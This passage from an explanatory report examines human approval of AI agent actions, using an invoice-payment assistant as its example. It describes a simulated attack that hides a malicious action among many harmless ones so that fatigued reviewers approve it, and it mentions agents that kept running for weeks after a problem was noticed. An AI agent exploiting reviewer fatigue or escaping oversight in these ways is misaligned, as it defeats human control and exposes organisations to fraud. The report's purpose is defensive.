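The general result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not fit the curve to data from real people. But Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, which supports the assumption. The percentages depend on a weak checker and a deliberately difficult set of actions, so a company should not copy the 64%.

Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker surrounded one malicious action with harmless ones. When the checker sent 88% of harmless actions for review, adding 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. A company can limit how many approval requests one supplier's messages can cause in a day and hold the rest until the next day.

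### Asking better questions

Reducing the number of requests helps only if users can understand the remaining ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt did not show what the action would do. For instance, a user who sees only a script's name cannot know what the script deletes. The invoice assistant's request should state the effect, such as "pay £1,840 to a supplier added last Tuesday", and show which email led to it.

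Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Some of those rejections may come from a preference for a different approach rather than concern about safety. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later step. The clerk could therefore approve the batch of suppliers at the start, while software checks each account number.

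Approval also has to come before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request made after an irreversible action as notification, not control. The person needs a useful alternative to approving the action as proposed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands the action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. A clerk could then correct the amount of a payment without rejecting it and starting again.

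The company can measure whether approval works by adding a few false payments that cannot be released to the queue each month and counting how many the reviewers stop. If reviewers stop one in seven, the company should not treat their approval as its main protection against fraud.

### What the six agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies advised organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks and narrow access. They also advised considering alternatives to agents, including dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Until security practices and standards mature, they recommend that organisations put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

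The guidance is less restrictive in its details than "low-risk tasks only" suggests. It also covers high-stakes actions, and recommends that several agents and a person all agree before such an action goes ahead. The easiest way to reconcile this with the low-risk rule is to split a task, so that the agent does the part the company can undo and a person does the rest. For example, an agent could reasonably prepare an invoice payment for release, but a person would send the money.

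The agencies also recommend widening access in stages, with regular evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's autonomy and when to reduce it. For the invoice assistant, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and draft payments that a clerk enters by hand | 300 drafts in a row without a serious error |
| 2 | Prepare payments of up to £500 to established suppliers | 1,000 payments in a row without a serious error, and a red-team exercise |
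| 3 | Prepare payments of up to £2,000, with approval only for the exceptions in the scoring table | No further stage planned |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials, as for the red-team results, gives an upper estimate of the error rate. If the agent makes no errors in 300 drafts, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. After 1,000 payments without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which is above the 0.2% (one in 500) at which the permission stopped paying for itself in the opening example. The company would need 1,500 error-free payments, or fifteen working days at 100 a day, to show that the rate is below 0.2%. These figures cover only ordinary mistakes on similar invoices, so the company still needs the red-team exercise to learn about attacks.

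Organisations should also be able to reduce an agent's access. The guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, if the assistant tries to change bank details and is refused, it could return to stage 1 until someone has investigated. It should also go back a stage when its model is replaced, because the earlier record describes a different system.

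### The case for broader access

Okta, which sells identity software, argues that agents are valuable because they work across systems. In its example, an account manager's routine task takes 28 steps in five applications, and an agent could complete it from one request. Okta calls an agent confined to a single system "safe but useless". It ran 10,000 simulated attacks and found that each additional service made an agent both more useful and easier to exploit. Okta recommends access that changes with the task, and it sells software for this.

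Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues instead that models can already handle more independence than people give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In August 2026 the company reported that business users who had adopted its automatic mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The people who chose that mode may already have been more productive, and none of these figures measures harm caused by agents.

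Tight limits can stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks, as the information-flow defences described earlier often did. If the invoice assistant could not search old correspondence, a clerk would have to trace unfamiliar order numbers instead. At ten such invoices a day and fifteen minutes each, that would take two and a half hours. People also work around controls that slow them down. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A company that sets strict rules and tolerates such workarounds may end up with less protection than one with looser rules that people follow.

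Restricting what an agent can do, but not what it can read, can remove much of the danger while keeping much of the benefit. The company could let a search agent read all the supplier correspondence but give it no tools for payments or email. It would recover most of the two and a half hours, and the main remaining risk would be what the search agent passes back to the assistant.

### What companies report doing

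Organisations seem to be moving faster than the agencies advise. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems reach data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common answer.

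Illumio published the survey, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). The company sells network segmentation, which divides a network so that a program in one part cannot reach the others. It benefits if readers conclude that agents need firmer boundaries, and it argues for them in its report. This interest does not make the answers false, but the 70% figure is easy to overinterpret because it counts an organisation that handed over one minor decision the same as one that handed over its payments. The figures for specific powers were much lower, with 29% comfortable letting AI deploy code changes unsupervised and 26% comfortable letting it grant or revoke access.

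Other industry surveys have similarly mixed results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. Cequence, a security company, found that 94% of IT and security leaders were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least privilege. Like Illumio, Cequence sells protection against the problem it measured. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, warns that a widely quoted research note on agent identity also draws on vendor-sponsored surveys with differing methods.

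Academic studies cover fewer organisations. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined 20 interviews with a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of them working on deployed agents. It found that teams made agents reliable mainly by designing the surrounding system well rather than by using better algorithms. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners supervised agents depended on the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. It cautions that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

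Usage records don't rely on people's own accounts of how careful they are, which can be overstated. Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring customers, and its own model classified the calls. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can undo most changes. The invoice assistant's share of irreversible actions would be far higher, because every email it sends counts as irreversible.

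The same records suggest that experienced users rely less on approving actions in advance and more on watching the agent and stepping in. New Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This approach works better for code than for payments, because users can usually restore code, but a payment may go through before anyone interrupts.

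### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice-president whom Zorz interviewed, suggests that the organisation that switched the agent on is accountable for it, whoever supplied the software. Within that organisation, he thinks the business leader who approved the use should be responsible for the outcome, and the chief information security officer (CISO) for limiting what the agent can reach and for how quickly someone can stop it. He adds that British and Australian financial regulators expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

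Many organisations have not settled how much access to give agents, and security staff tend to become responsible by default. In *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a survey of 600 respondents by the security company Trellix, which found that CISOs worry about their own liability for agents. It also found that detecting and responding to an incident took 15 hours on average. A CISO who had no say in whether to use an agent for payments is a poor choice to answer for that decision.

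The finance director would be responsible for the decision to use the invoice assistant and for any losses it causes. The CISO would be responsible for the enforcement point, the logs and the means of shutting the assistant down. Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop it without waiting for either of them, since OpenAI's agents kept running for weeks after staff first noticed a problem. The clerk would be responsible for the tasks they set and the payments they approve.

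The clerk's share of the blame should depend on whether they could realistically have checked each request. If the company sends a clerk 18 clear requests a day and the clerk approves an obvious fraud, it is fair to ask the clerk why. If it sends 500 a day, Anthropic's results suggest that almost anyone would have missed the fraud, and the person who designed the process should be held responsible for the loss.
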